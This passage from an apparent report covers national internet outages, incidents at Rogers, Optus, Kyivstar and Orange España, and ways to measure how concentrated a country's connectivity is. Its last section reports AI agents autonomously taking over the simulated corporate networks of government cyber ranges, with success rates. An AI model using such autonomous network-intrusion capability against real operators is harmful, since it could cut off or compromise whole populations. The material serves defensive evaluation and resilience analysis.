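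| Iran, January 2026 | Government order | Nearly all | About 19 days | Authorities relaxed the restrictions |
| Iran, February to May 2026 | Government order | Nearly all | 88 days | Authorities reopened access gradually |
| Rogers, Canada, 2022 | Mistake during an upgrade | Over 12 million customers, about 30% | 26 hours | Staff travelled to sites and restored routers |
| Optus, Australia, 2023 | Routers disconnected after a routing change | Over 10 million customers, nearly 40% | Up to about 14 hours | Staff reset routers, some of them on site |
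| Kyivstar, Ukraine, 2023 | Destructive intrusion | Nearly 24 million customers, over half | Several days | Staff rebuilt systems in stages |
| Orange España, Spain, 2024 | Misuse of a registry account | Many customers of one large operator | About 3 to 4.5 hours | Removal of the false record |
| Tonga, 2022 | Volcanic eruption broke a cable | Nearly all | About 5 weeks | A ship repaired the cable |
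| West Africa, 2024 | Damage to four cables | From slight to nearly all, depending on the country | Hours to weeks | Operators rerouted traffic, then ships made repairs |
| Pakistan, November 2026 | Cable fault | Traffic down by up to 36% | About 8 hours of heavy rerouting | Operators moved traffic to other links |
| Cuba, March 16, 2026 | Collapse of the power grid | Traffic down by about 65% | Over 30 hours | Engineers restored electricity |

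### Government shutdowns

Shortly after midnight on January 28, 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's main operators withdrew their routes one after another. About 3,500 prefixes disappeared within roughly 20 minutes. A smaller provider whose customers included the stock exchange stayed online for a few more days, then went offline too. The operators announced their routes again on February 2.

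Iran's recent shutdowns were longer and more selective. The first began on the evening of January 8, 2026. Traffic stayed near zero until January 21, when a small amount returned for just over a day. Another brief restoration followed on January 25, and a stronger recovery began on January 27. Nearly all of Iran's addresses in IPv6, the newer of the two address systems, had disappeared from the routing table several hours before traffic fell. Cloudflare suggests this was an early sign of the shutdown rather than its cause.

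The second shutdown began on February 28, as military strikes on Iran escalated, and traffic fell to well under 1% of its earlier level. Reports described lists of approved websites and special SIM cards that gave selected users more access. This selective access helps to explain why the government filtered traffic instead of withdrawing routes as Egypt had done. Withdrawing a route cuts off everyone who uses its addresses, including officials and banks, while filtering allows exceptions.

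Access also came back gradually. Traffic reached 40% of its pre-shutdown level on May 27, later rose as high as 90%, and then settled at about 59%. Cloudflare pointed out that this was similar to the volume in February, between the two shutdowns, so Iran's traffic returned to a level that the January shutdown had already reduced.

A shutdown can also stop traffic that never leaves the country. On January 13, 2026, two days before Uganda's presidential election, the regulator told mobile operators to suspend public internet access. Traffic at the national internet exchange fell from about 72 gigabits per second to 1. An exchange normally keeps local services running when a cable breaks, but it can't help if operators have disconnected their own users. Partial service returned after four days, and the regulator announced full restoration on January 26.

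A government can order every operator to cut service, and each operator's staff will carry out the order with their own passwords and equipment. To get the same result, an outside attacker would have to gain control of each operator separately or find something they all depend on. Governments can also end a shutdown whenever they choose, so its length is poor evidence of how long operators would need to recover from an attack.

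### Broken cables and power cuts

Cable damage caused one of the longest national outages on record. On January 15, 2022, the eruption of the Hunga Tonga–Hunga Haʻapai volcano broke the cable that linked Tonga to Fiji. Satellite links provided limited service while a repair ship travelled to the islands and replaced a long section of the cable. The connection returned on February 22, more than five weeks after the eruption.

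Having several cables keeps a country connected only if they don't all break together. On March 14, 2024, four cables failed off Côte d'Ivoire, probably because of an undersea landslide, and more than ten countries lost capacity. The cables had different owners and landed in different places, but they crossed the same stretch of seabed, so this was a common-cause failure. Operators with access to undamaged cables moved traffic onto them within hours or days, while ships took weeks to repair the broken ones. Pakistan's loss of traffic in November 2026 was much smaller, partly because its operators still had other international links.

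Power failures are more frequent and usually shorter. Cuba's grid had three large failures in March 2026. Each time, internet traffic fell by about 50% to 77% and took 17 to 31 hours to recover. Lagonsin reports that Cuba had four more grid-related outages in the third quarter. Paraguay's traffic fell by as much as 72% for about three hours on February 18, after important transmission lines failed.

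Operators can do little to shorten these outages once batteries and generators run out. In the Dominican Republic, a grid failure on February 23 cut off much of the country for about 13 hours. The authorities said they had fully restored the grid at 11:53 p.m., and internet traffic returned to normal around midnight.

A power fault can also disable providers that compete with each other. In Honduras, a power failure at a single interconnection facility affected at least 11 large providers and cut national web traffic by 63% for about three hours. A fault can also affect more than one country, because grids cross borders. On January 31, 2026, a fault on the lines between Romania and Moldova and the lines between western and central Ukraine caused power cuts in Moldova and Ukraine. Traffic from Moldova, Kyiv and Kharkiv dropped by as much as 46%.

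### Mistakes at Rogers and Optus

On July 8, 2022, more than 12 million customers of Rogers, one of Canada's largest operators, lost service for up to 26 hours. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review published by Canada's telecom regulator, traces the outage to an error during a planned upgrade. While tidying up router settings, staff deleted a filter that controlled how much routing information reached the core routers, the machines at the centre of the network. These routers suddenly received more routing information than they could process and crashed within minutes.

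Rogers carried its mobile, home internet, landline and business services over the same core, so they all failed together. Customers couldn't make emergency calls, and the outage disrupted electronic payments across the country. According to the review, this shared design is common among operators, who use it to balance cost and performance.

Rogers's core routers had no limit on how many routes they would accept. According to Xona Partners, such a limit could have prevented the failure. Better review might also have caught the mistake. Rogers had originally rated its seven-stage upgrade as high risk, but after the earlier stages went well, its risk-assessment algorithm rated the sixth stage as low risk, so staff didn't have to test the change in a laboratory or get approval from more senior people.

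The engineers then couldn't reach the equipment they needed to repair, because Rogers ran its management network over the core that had just crashed and its operations centre had no backup connection from another company. Rogers had to send people to the failed routers. Many of them relied on Rogers phones, so the company sent out SIM cards from competing operators to let them talk to each other. Staff didn't have the routers' error logs and had to rule out several other changes made that same night, so they took about 14 hours, more than half of the outage, to find the cause.

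Optus, one of Australia's largest operators, had the kind of limits that Rogers lacked but still suffered a national outage. On November 8, 2023, its network received a large number of routing changes after a software upgrade in the international network of its parent company, Singtel. According to Optus's submission to an Australian Senate inquiry, about 90 routers exceeded their preset limits and disconnected themselves from the core. More than 10 million customers lost service, and over 2,000 people could not reach the emergency number.

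The limits on incoming routes in Optus's routers were the manufacturer's defaults. They protected each router from overload, but because so many routers had similar limits, the routers all disconnected at about the same time. As at Rogers, staff had to travel to some sites to reconnect equipment by hand. Operators that use such limits also need to plan for many routers reaching them at once.

At both companies, an ordinary change accidentally caused a major outage. Someone with the same access could have caused a comparable outage on purpose. Getting that access would have been the difficult part. The length of the outage would have depended heavily on whether engineers could still reach their equipment.

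### The destruction of Kyivstar's systems

The clearest case of a national outage caused by intruders began at about 5 a.m. on December 12, 2023, at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest telecom operator. Hackers destroyed some functions of its core network, according to The Record's *Hackers damaged some infrastructure of Ukraine's Kyivstar telecom company*. Nearly 24 million customers lost their mobile signal and internet access, many of them for days.

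The intruders had spent months preparing. The Record's *CEO of Ukraine's largest telecom operator describes Russian cyberattack* quotes Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, as saying that they had first tried to get in by March 2023, succeeded by May, and probably gained full access in November. Kyivstar's chief executive, Oleksandr Komarov, said they had probably started with an employee's account and moved to accounts with administrative privileges. They then took control of Active Directory, the central system that manages an organisation's users and permissions.

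How the hackers got the first account is still uncertain. According to the Kyiv Post, Komarov mentioned two possible explanations at the same conference, one involving compromised accounts between Kyivstar and a service provider. Vitiuk thought an insider was unlikely, because someone inside the company could have given them access much faster.

Kyivstar lacked strong enough barriers between its internal systems. The company had spent millions of dollars on security, employed 50 people to work on it, and already divided its network into zones. But Komarov said that the infrastructure was too centralised, as is common in the industry, and that this made it easier for the hackers to move around. He planned to divide it into much smaller zones, each with its own access checks.

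The hackers had destroyed hundreds of servers and wiped thousands of computers, which slowed the repair because Kyivstar had to rebuild systems rather than reverse a faulty setting. The damage also made it harder for investigators to trace the hackers' movements. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU helps Kyivstar restore network operation*, a statement from the day after the attack, said that restoring services under the necessary security procedures would take time. Kyivstar restored some landline services that day, but mobile service was still down. TelecomTV's *Kyivstar completes preliminary assessment of the financial impact of the cyberattack* describes a recovery in several stages, starting with voice and data.

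Recovery could have taken much longer if a second wave of attacks, on physical equipment, had not failed. Komarov said that it could have damaged nearly 100,000 of the base stations that connect phones to the network, and that repairing them by hand would have taken months. Kyivstar was partly lucky, because the two waves interfered with each other. Komarov credited the company's quick decision to disconnect equipment and its use of several manufacturers, which the hackers had not taken into account. The systems that the hackers wiped, by contrast, had depended on one central directory.

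### The stolen password at Orange España

Less than a month later, on January 3, 2024, an intruder disrupted Orange España, Spain's second-largest mobile operator, without breaking into its network. This is the carrier with the weak registry password discussed earlier among the deliberate routing incidents. According to APNIC's *Digging into the Orange España Hack* (2024), the intruder found the password in a public leak of stolen credentials and used it to log into the company's account at RIPE NCC, Europe's address registry. The intruder then changed the signed records that specify which network may announce Orange's addresses.

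Many networks check routes against those records to stop hijacks. After the changes, Orange's genuine announcements appeared to be false, so these networks rejected them, which helped to cut Orange off. A false record does more harm as more networks perform these checks.

*Signed but not secure* (Cartwright-Cox, 2024) reconstructs the timeline. The first changes appeared nearly five hours before traffic was seriously affected, and the most harmful ones, which covered about two million addresses, came about 40 minutes before it was. The false record disappeared roughly three hours after the serious disruption began, and most of Orange's addresses were reachable again about 90 minutes later. IMDA, Singapore's telecom regulator, puts the outage at around three hours.

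The account's missing control was a second login step, such as a code from a phone. An alert for changes to Orange's registry records might also have given its staff several hours to act before customers noticed anything. Once the outage began, Orange couldn't fix it from its own routers, because other networks were rejecting its routes based on those records. After the records were corrected, each network still had to fetch the updated copies on its own schedule, which probably explains at least part of the last 90 minutes.

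Both intruders got in through accounts rather than by attacking BGP. The Kyivstar attack took months of work and disrupted service for days, while someone with a leaked password disrupted Orange's service for a few hours with almost no effort and without damaging the company's equipment. Skill mattered much more for keeping customers offline than for cutting them off.

### When is an outage an attack?

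Some groups claim responsibility for outages they may not have caused, and news coverage can exaggerate attacks that did happen. In early November 2016, news outlets reported that an attack had taken all of Liberia offline. The attacker had used Mirai, malicious software that took over cameras and other household devices, to flood the Liberian mobile operator Lonestar with traffic. But the manager of the consortium that ran the country's undersea cable connection told the journalist Brian Krebs that neither the cable nor the local internet exchange had been down in the previous three weeks.

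In January 2019, a British court sentenced Daniel Kaye to 32 months in prison for offences that included attacks on Lonestar. Someone at a rival operator had paid for the attacks. Britain's National Crime Agency said that the traffic in November 2016 had disabled internet access across Liberia, but this is hard to reconcile with the consortium's records. The evidence for a national blackout is weak. Lonestar's customers may well have been offline while other networks kept working, which could have looked like a national outage from abroad.

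AT&T customers in Texas lost internet service on September 7, 2026, and whether an attack caused the outage is disputed. *Iranian hacker group claims responsibility for Dallas internet outage* (Castillo, 2026) reports that parts of Dallas lost service for hours. The next day, a group called APT IRAN claimed that it had disrupted AT&T in Dallas and three other Texas cities and had broken into a water utility. AT&T said that it had no evidence to support this and that its assessment pointed to attempted cable theft, according to Tech Times UK's *Iran Hackers Claim They Crippled AT&T in Texas* (2026).

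AT&T's explanation is more plausible. Cable damage is common, and a month earlier Verizon had blamed an outage affecting thousands of its customers on vandals who cut several fibre lines, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Vandalized fiber lines cause Verizon service outage for thousands of SoCal customers* (2026). APT IRAN released a video that supposedly showed access to a control system, but it did not demonstrate access to AT&T's network. The group had also said on September 4 that any disruption to infrastructure, whatever its size, should be seen as part of the confrontation between Iran and the United States, which would let it take credit for almost any fault.

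AT&T also has a reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't involve a break-in, and its statement alone isn't conclusive. Photographs of the damaged cable, repair records or a police report would be much stronger evidence. The Orange España case is easier to judge because public archives recorded the changes to its signed records. At Kyivstar, the company and the security service both confirmed an intrusion and described what the hackers had destroyed, so the evidence doesn't depend on the claim of responsibility by a group that Ukraine linked to Russian military intelligence.

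A run of failures in the United States in November 2026 led many people to suspect AI agents. Within about a week, customers had trouble using JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft's email service failed, United Airlines delayed flights, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) found no evidence of AI-assisted hacking. Chase blamed an internal software bug, Microsoft blamed an old bug combined with heavy traffic and reduced capacity, and the FAA said a flood of network traffic had overwhelmed older equipment. These were failures of particular services, and most people's internet connections kept working.

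AI may have contributed in another way. AI models can find and exploit software flaws so quickly that organisations are hurrying to fix them, and rushed changes can themselves cause outages. Walker also reports that AI has increased the amount of new code people have to review. But some of the experts she interviewed doubted that AI had played any part.

Whether outages seemed to have become more common depended on the period. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints from users, received nearly six million reports from the United States in the week ending November 16, its highest weekly total in a year. But over the previous 30 days, it had recorded three major outages, fewer than the typical five.

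## How concentrated is a country's connectivity?

The outages at Rogers, Optus and Kyivstar were so large because each company served around a third or more of its country's people. Researchers can measure this kind of dependence before anything fails by counting companies, customers, addresses or routes. Because these measures count different things, a country can look safe on one and fragile on another.

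### Networks with foreign links

In late 2012, after Syria lost its entire connection, the monitoring company Renesys counted the domestic providers in each country that had direct connections to foreign ones. It found them in the global routing table, according to Nextgov's *What's your country's risk of Internet blackout?* (2012). Quartz lists the four levels of risk that Renesys used. A country with one or two such providers was at severe risk of disconnection, and a country with fewer than ten was probably at significant risk. Between ten and about 40, the risk was fairly low. Countries with more than 40 were likely to be extremely resistant, and there were about 32 of them, according to Gizmodo's *Could an Internet Blackout Happen in Your Country?*

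The reasoning is that anyone who wants to disconnect a country has to deal with every provider at its border. Renesys (2013) called this a hypothesis in its slides a year later. CAIDA, an internet research centre in San Diego, points out that the count covers only one scenario, in which a government forces local operators to shut down their international links. The count also gives every provider the same weight regardless of size, so a country with 41 providers would fall in the safest group even if one served 95% of users.

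### Market shares

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to measure competition, takes size into account. It is the sum of the squares of the operators' market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If the shares are fractions, the index is 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 for a market with many small operators. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized operators that would produce the same index.

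Suppose a country has three operators. Larch serves 60% of users, Maple 30% and Oak 10%. The index is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, equivalent to about 2.2 equal-sized operators. Oak barely affects the result, because squaring shrinks small shares much more than large ones.

The Internet Society calculates this index for 237 countries, using shares in per cent instead of fractions, so 0.46 becomes 4,600. Its *Internet Market Competition in 2026* (2026) rates competition as poor or very poor in three out of four countries. Those ratings start just above 2,000, so these countries' markets are as concentrated as if they had fewer than five equal-sized operators. Only two countries scored below 500, which is equivalent to more than 20 equal-sized operators. Between May 2025 and April 2026, 28 countries moved to a better rating and nine to a worse one.

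Operators usually keep their customer numbers private, and there is very little public data on their relative size (APNIC Labs, 2024). The Internet Society therefore relies on APNIC's estimates, which come from a sample of users. In one large country, the number of samples fell from 15.5 million in 2021 to 171,000 in 2026, and the number of networks observed fell from 2,297 to 425. The country's rating got worse over the past year, partly because of mergers and stricter licensing rules, but the smaller sample may also explain some of the change.

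A country's index can also improve while the country becomes dependent on a new provider. One satellite company was among the five largest providers in six countries in April 2023 and in 90 countries at some time between 2025 and 2026. It adds competition in most of these markets, which tends to lower their indexes. But a fault in its network could now affect users in all of these countries at once, and an index calculated separately for each country doesn't measure that shared risk.

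### Who carries the traffic

Market shares describe the companies that people pay, but those companies often buy transit from other networks. Suppose Larch and Maple both buy all their transit from a foreign network called Pine, while Oak buys from another called Rowan. If Pine fails, 90% of the country's users lose their international connection, even though the market index is still 0.46. If a third of Larch's customers move to Maple, the shares become 40%, 50% and 10%, and the index improves to 0.42, but 90% of users still depend on Pine.

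AS hegemony is a measure of this kind of dependence. Fontugne, Shah and Aben (2017), in *The (thin) Bridges of AS Connectivity*, started from an older measure, betweenness centrality, the fraction of all internet paths that pass through a given network. Nobody can see all the paths, and the 326 public vantage points they used in 2016 revealed only 0.6% of them. A network that hosts a vantage point, or is next to one, appears on far too many of the visible paths. In an example with 13 networks, this bias made a network at the edge that carried nobody else's traffic look more than twice as central as a regional provider.

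To correct this, Fontugne and colleagues calculate the fraction separately for each vantage point. They then discard the highest and lowest tenth of the results and average the rest. If there are n vantage points and k is a tenth of n, rounded down, the hegemony of network v is:

H(v) = [BC₍ₖ₊₁₎(v) + … + BC₍ₙ₋ₖ₎(v)] / (n − 2k)

Here BC₍ⱼ₎(v) is the fraction of one vantage point's paths that pass through v, and j ranks the vantage points from the lowest fraction to the highest. For IPv4, paths to larger address blocks count for more. If a network has only one provider, that provider's hegemony over it is 1.

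In monthly routing data from January 2004 to September 2017, most networks became less central by this measure, because more of them exchanged traffic directly. But the eight most central networks, all large international carriers, held steady or became more central. The highest score for any network in IPv4 was 0.19, in 2012. In IPv6, one network reached 0.46 in 2017, more than six times the score of the next. Direct connections at the edge of the internet had made local traffic less dependent on large carriers, but traffic to distant places still relied on a few of them.

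Hegemony describes dependence on a network across the whole internet or for one other network. Gamero-Garrido, Carisimo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Nations' Exposure to Traffic Observation and Selective Tampering*, designed a measure for whole countries called country-level transit influence (CTI). For a network N and a country C:

CTI(N, C) = Σₘ (wₘ / |M|) × Σₚ (aₚ / A) × (1 / d)

The first sum runs over the set M of vantage points outside the country, and |M| is their number. The weight wₘ keeps a network with several vantage points from counting several times. The second sum runs over every prefix p whose route passes through N on its way to the country. Each prefix contributes the fraction of the country's addresses that it contains (aₚ / A), divided by the number of steps d between N and the network that announces the prefix. A direct provider gets full credit, and a provider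 one step further away gets half. More distant networks are discounted because they are more likely to have alternatives that don't appear in public data.

The study covered 75 countries that receive most of their international traffic through paid transit. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues identified them by tracing paths into 100 candidate countries for two weeks in May 2020 and excluding 25 where they lacked evidence that transit dominated. The remaining 75 had about a billion internet users in total. In the median country, the most influential network carried traffic to 35% of addresses, and in 34 countries the figure was over 40%. The second-ranked network's figure was on average half of the first's. The team could match a network to an undersea cable in 51 coastal and island countries, and a cable operator ranked first in 36 of them.

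Eight networks, most of them global carriers, each ranked among the five most influential in at least 12 countries. In more than a third of the countries studied, at least one of the top five networks belonged to a government. Together, the networks a government owned served as provider or carrier for between 1% and 97% of the country's addresses, depending on the country.

Operators in six of the countries confirmed 27 of the 30 networks that the study had ranked in their top fives. This is good evidence that CTI identifies the right networks, but it doesn't validate the exact scores. CTI treats all addresses alike, although some serve far more people than others. It was also designed to find networks that could spy on traffic or tamper with it. Unused backup links matter little for that purpose, but they could keep a country online during an outage.

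The table compares the measures for the invented country. It assumes that the operators' shares of addresses match their shares of users.

| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic networks with direct foreign links | 3 | "Significant risk" on the Renesys scale |
| HHI of the three operators | 0.46 | About 2.2 equal-sized operators |
| HHI of the two transit networks | 0.82 | About 1.2 equal-sized transit networks |
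| Hegemony of Pine, averaged over the country's addresses | 0.9 | Routes to 90% of addresses pass through Pine |
| CTI of Pine | 0.9 | The same, because Pine is a direct provider |
| CTI of Pine with another network in between | 0.45 | Half the score, although the same 90% may depend on it |

The last row shows that the failure of a network with a low CTI score can still do a lot of harm. If Larch and Maple bought transit from two different networks that both relied entirely on Pine, a failure at Pine would do just as much harm, but Pine's score would be halved.

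### A single score for resilience

The Internet Society also combines many indicators into one score. Internet Society's *Internet Resilience Index Methodology* groups them under infrastructure, performance, security and market conditions, each of which contributes a quarter of the total. It first rescales each indicator to run from the weakest country to the strongest:

I = (x − min) / (max − min)

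For indicators where a high value is bad, such as market concentration, it subtracts the result from 1. It then takes weighted sums at each level. One indicator applies the HHI to transit networks' hegemony scores, so it would show the dependence on Pine that market shares don't show.

However, this indicator makes up only 3.75% of the total score. Market concentration and the average number of transit providers per network each make up another 3.75%. Upload and download speeds together make up 15%, more than all three combined. A country with fast connections could therefore get a good score even if nearly all of its traffic went through one network. None of the indicators covers undersea cables. A country's score can also change when the strongest or weakest country changes, even if nothing changes in the country itself.

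The index also lacks some data. In November 2025, the Internet Society (2025) published a revision that improved how it estimates missing values but reduced the number of countries in the index from 186 to 180. The index may be useful for comparing general conditions, but a government that wants to know what one failure would do needs the separate indicators and a map of its cables.

### What routing data hide

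A BGP path doesn't show the cables, buildings or equipment that the networks along it use, so networks that look independent could still fail from the same cause. If Maple switched from Pine to Rowan, the share of users who depend on Pine would fall from 90% to 60%. But if Pine and Rowan leased capacity on the same cable, one break could still affect everyone.

Shared equipment is harder to find than shared transit because BGP messages don't identify a router's manufacturer. Competing operators could share a weakness if they bought the same equipment, just as the routers within Optus had similar default limits. Governments sometimes exclude a manufacturer they distrust. This may remove one risk but add another if every operator then buys from the same remaining supplier. *Weaponized Interdependence or Shared Resilience?* (2026) argues that efforts to exclude vendors and move undersea cables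 into "trusted corridors" threaten to reduce redundancy.

Cloud and name services can also be a common point of failure. *Assessing Resilience in Authoritative DNS Infrastructure Supporting Government Services* (2025) examined the name servers behind government websites in six countries. The most widespread problem it found was weak backup across different networks, especially for the primary servers. In three of the countries, government services also relied more heavily on cloud providers. If one of these providers failed, people could lose access to many government services at once, even if their own connections still worked. The three-operator example doesn't account for this kind of failure.

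Even when a backup route exists, it may be too small. Suppose a country has two international links that can each carry 100 units of traffic, and each normally carries 80. If one fails, the other can carry only 100 of the 160 units, so more than a third of the traffic can't get through. Every prefix still has a route, so the routing table doesn't reveal the shortage. *Graph Metrics for Internet Robustness* (2021), a survey of ways to measure robustness, notes more generally that counting alternative paths is not enough without traffic loads and capacity.

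During the cable fault off Pakistan in November 2026, BGPKIT found that the affected transit provider had repeated its own network number in about 1.3 million routing announcements in one day, 19 times the usual amount. Repeating the number makes a path look longer, which encourages other networks to send traffic another way. The public data showed that the provider was moving traffic, but not how much spare capacity the other links had.

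### Combining maps of cables and routes

Researchers have tried to find these shared dependencies by matching routing data with maps of physical infrastructure. The usual method starts with a traceroute, a test that lists the routers data passes through and how long it takes to reach each one. If two consecutive routers are on different continents, the data probably crossed an undersea cable between them, but it is difficult to work out which one.

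*Nautilus* (2023) found at least one matching cable for about 80% of the links that seemed to cross the sea, and its matches covered 91% of active cables. These figures don't show how many matches were correct. To check that, the study looked at whether links disappeared when their matched cable failed, ran extra tests between devices near landing points, and compared its matches with two operators' published maps.

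*Calypso's Voyage* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why such matches can be wrong. About 22% of the companies in the study lease all their cable capacity, so a list of cable owners would miss them. Operators also use tunnels that make two distant routers look like neighbours, even when the data crosses several cables and countries. The routers at each end can be more than 1,000 km inland, beyond the distance that Nautilus searches for a landing point. Nautilus also skips links where a router between the two ends doesn't respond, which would have removed 40.7% of the links in the study's test data.

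Their own tool, Calypso, adds leasing agreements and inland connections. Experts from cable operators confirmed 56 of 66 of its matches (85%), a small sample but more direct evidence than coverage alone. Calypso also calculates the share of traceroutes that use each cable. According to Wang and colleagues, these shares explain why one cable failure in 2024 severely affected one African country and barely affected another, while a second failure a few weeks later did the reverse. Because traceroutes are test paths, the shares don't show how much traffic each cable carries.

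Another approach is to look for places where separate systems come close together. Sahoo and Acharya (2026), in *Disjoint in Name Only*, define an index for two routes that share no network or link. It is the total risk weight of the physical resources that both routes use, divided by the total for the resources that at least one of them uses. If two routes share a landing site with a weight of 3, and each also uses its own inland cable with a weight of 1, the index is 3 / (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.6, although the routes look completely separate in BGP.

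Outsiders can't calculate the real index because carriers don't publish the resources they use, so Sahoo and Acharya tested three public clues. The first was whether routes disappeared within the same minute when cables or other infrastructure failed, but routing data alone proved a poor guide to shared cables. None of the 12 pairs of network groups they monitored showed a simultaneous loss, while randomly shifted data produced coincidences 44% of the time. After a real failure, routes changed at different moments, often over a long period.

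Shared buildings were a better clue. The study compared the sites that 47 large operators list in a public database. Two operators typically had some sites in common if they were from the same region and none if they were from different regions. Eighteen of the 47 were present at a single campus. A fire or power failure there could affect all 18, although the database doesn't show how much of their traffic goes through the campus.

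The study also grouped 68 undersea cable systems into 12 international corridors and checked which pairs in each corridor reached land within 25 km of each other. Depending on the corridor, between 31% and 100% of pairs did. The same test flagged 10 of 11 pairs of cables damaged in the same event in 2024, compared with about 10% of pairs from different corridors. Landing sites therefore help identify cables that share risk, but most local accidents would not damage every cable within a 25 km zone. Cables can also run close together far from shore, as the four that failed off Côte d'Ivoire did.

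*Robustness Analysis of Australia's Internet Using a Multilayer Network Model* (Lang, Roughan and Ye, 2026) tests what happens when shared routes fail. The model covers the connections between cities for six operators. It treats all cables along the same road or railway as failing together, and each undersea cable as a separate risk. Of the resulting 51 sections of shared infrastructure, nine (about 18%) would affect all six operators if they failed, while a third would affect only one.

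They then removed every section in turn and every possible pair. No single failure split the combined network. Of the 1,275 pairs, 111 cut at least one operator's own network into pieces, but in 96 of those cases (86%) the pieces could still reach each other through other operators.

This is encouraging evidence for diversity, but the figure is probably too optimistic. The model lets traffic use any physical path, including through a competitor's network. Under the usual rules of peering, an operator wouldn't carry traffic between two parts of a rival's network without a separate agreement. The model also ignores capacity, and it covers cable failures between cities but not a mistake or intrusion that disables an entire operator. But it may overstate how often cables along the same road would fail together, since some may run on opposite sides of it.

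### Does concentration help defenders?

A few large operators can be easier to protect than many small ones. They can afford specialist staff, and a government can bring three companies together in an emergency much faster than 50. When a large transit network filters out bad route announcements, it also protects the networks that connect through it. But one large operator without such a filter can spread a customer's mistake around the world, as Verizon did in 2019.

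Gamero-Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that one dominant network may have better security than many smaller ones with tight budgets. But they argue that a capable state could infiltrate any network, and that compromising many at once may be harder. Which point matters more depends on whether the aim is to reduce average harm or to prevent a total loss.

Concentration can reduce the average share of users that attacks disconnect while making a nationwide outage more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one operator serves everyone in a country, and the chance that an attack disables it in a given year is 5%. In another country, ten operators each serve a tenth of users, and the chance for each is 20% because they have less money for security. On average, attacks disconnect 5% of users a year in the first country and 20% in the second. But the chance that everyone loses service is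 5% in the first country. In the second, if the attacks are independent, the chance that all ten operators are disabled in the same year, let alone at the same time, is about one in ten million.

Shared dependence removes most of that advantage. Suppose all ten operators let the same contractor manage their equipment, and an attacker has a 5% chance of using the contractor to disable them all. The second country is then at least as likely as the first to suffer a total loss, and it still has more frequent small outages. Its market index would still be excellent or nearly so.

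Real operators are harder to compare. Kyivstar's spending on security did not prevent its outage, but one case can't show whether several smaller operators would have done better. The Internet Society's *Market Concentration* page, which tracks six markets for core internet services, says there is still no clear way to distinguish healthy economies of scale from centralisation.

Concentration is a clearer weakness when an attack is meant to cut off a whole country, because the attacker has to disable nearly every operator at about the same time. Breaking into them one by one would mean staying hidden in the first networks while working on the last. If each intrusion had a 10% chance of being discovered before the attacker was ready, defenders would have about a 65% chance of discovering at least one of ten. That discovery would help the other nine operators only if they were warned quickly,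 which is easier when there are fewer operators.

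## What have AI agents done in network attack tests and in real intrusions at telecom operators?

AI agents could help attackers work faster, which gives defenders less time to discover an intrusion, and with fewer people, which lets attackers attempt more intrusions at once. During 2026, agents went from sometimes taking over a small, weakly defended practice network to reliably taking over a much better protected one. Attackers also used AI inside at least two telecom operators. Published accounts of those intrusions describe access to data rather than lost connections.

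### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, tests them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attack or defence. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. It has about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete, according to NIST.

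In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, became the first to complete all 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next-best model averaged 16. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Results were still improving at that point, so a higher limit would probably have raised the score.

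Mythos Preview also solved 73% of expert-level exercises that each test a single skill. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025. A range is a better guide to real attacks than these exercises because the agent has to link dozens of steps across several machines, and one step it can't solve may end the attempt.

The Last Ones was a fairly easy target, however. Mythos Preview had access to the network from the start, nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

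Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar results, completing the same range in 2 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Ten runs are too few to rank the two models, because a model that succeeds half the time would still complete three or fewer in about one of every six sets of ten runs.

AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, included technology for controlling industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the result showed little about its skill with industrial systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10 a month later.

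### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that earlier ranges had a weak path built in for models to find, but this one did not. A US security firm helped AISI build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design.

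The corporate, management and research systems each had their own Active Directory, the kind of central user directory that Kyivstar's intruders took over. Administrators had a dedicated computer for sensitive work, internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and the machines ran security software. Each agent started on a computer attached to the network, with no account in the company's directories. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave it no other guidance.

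Two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they finished, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The table shows the published results for all three ranges.

| Range | Model | Published | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
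| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

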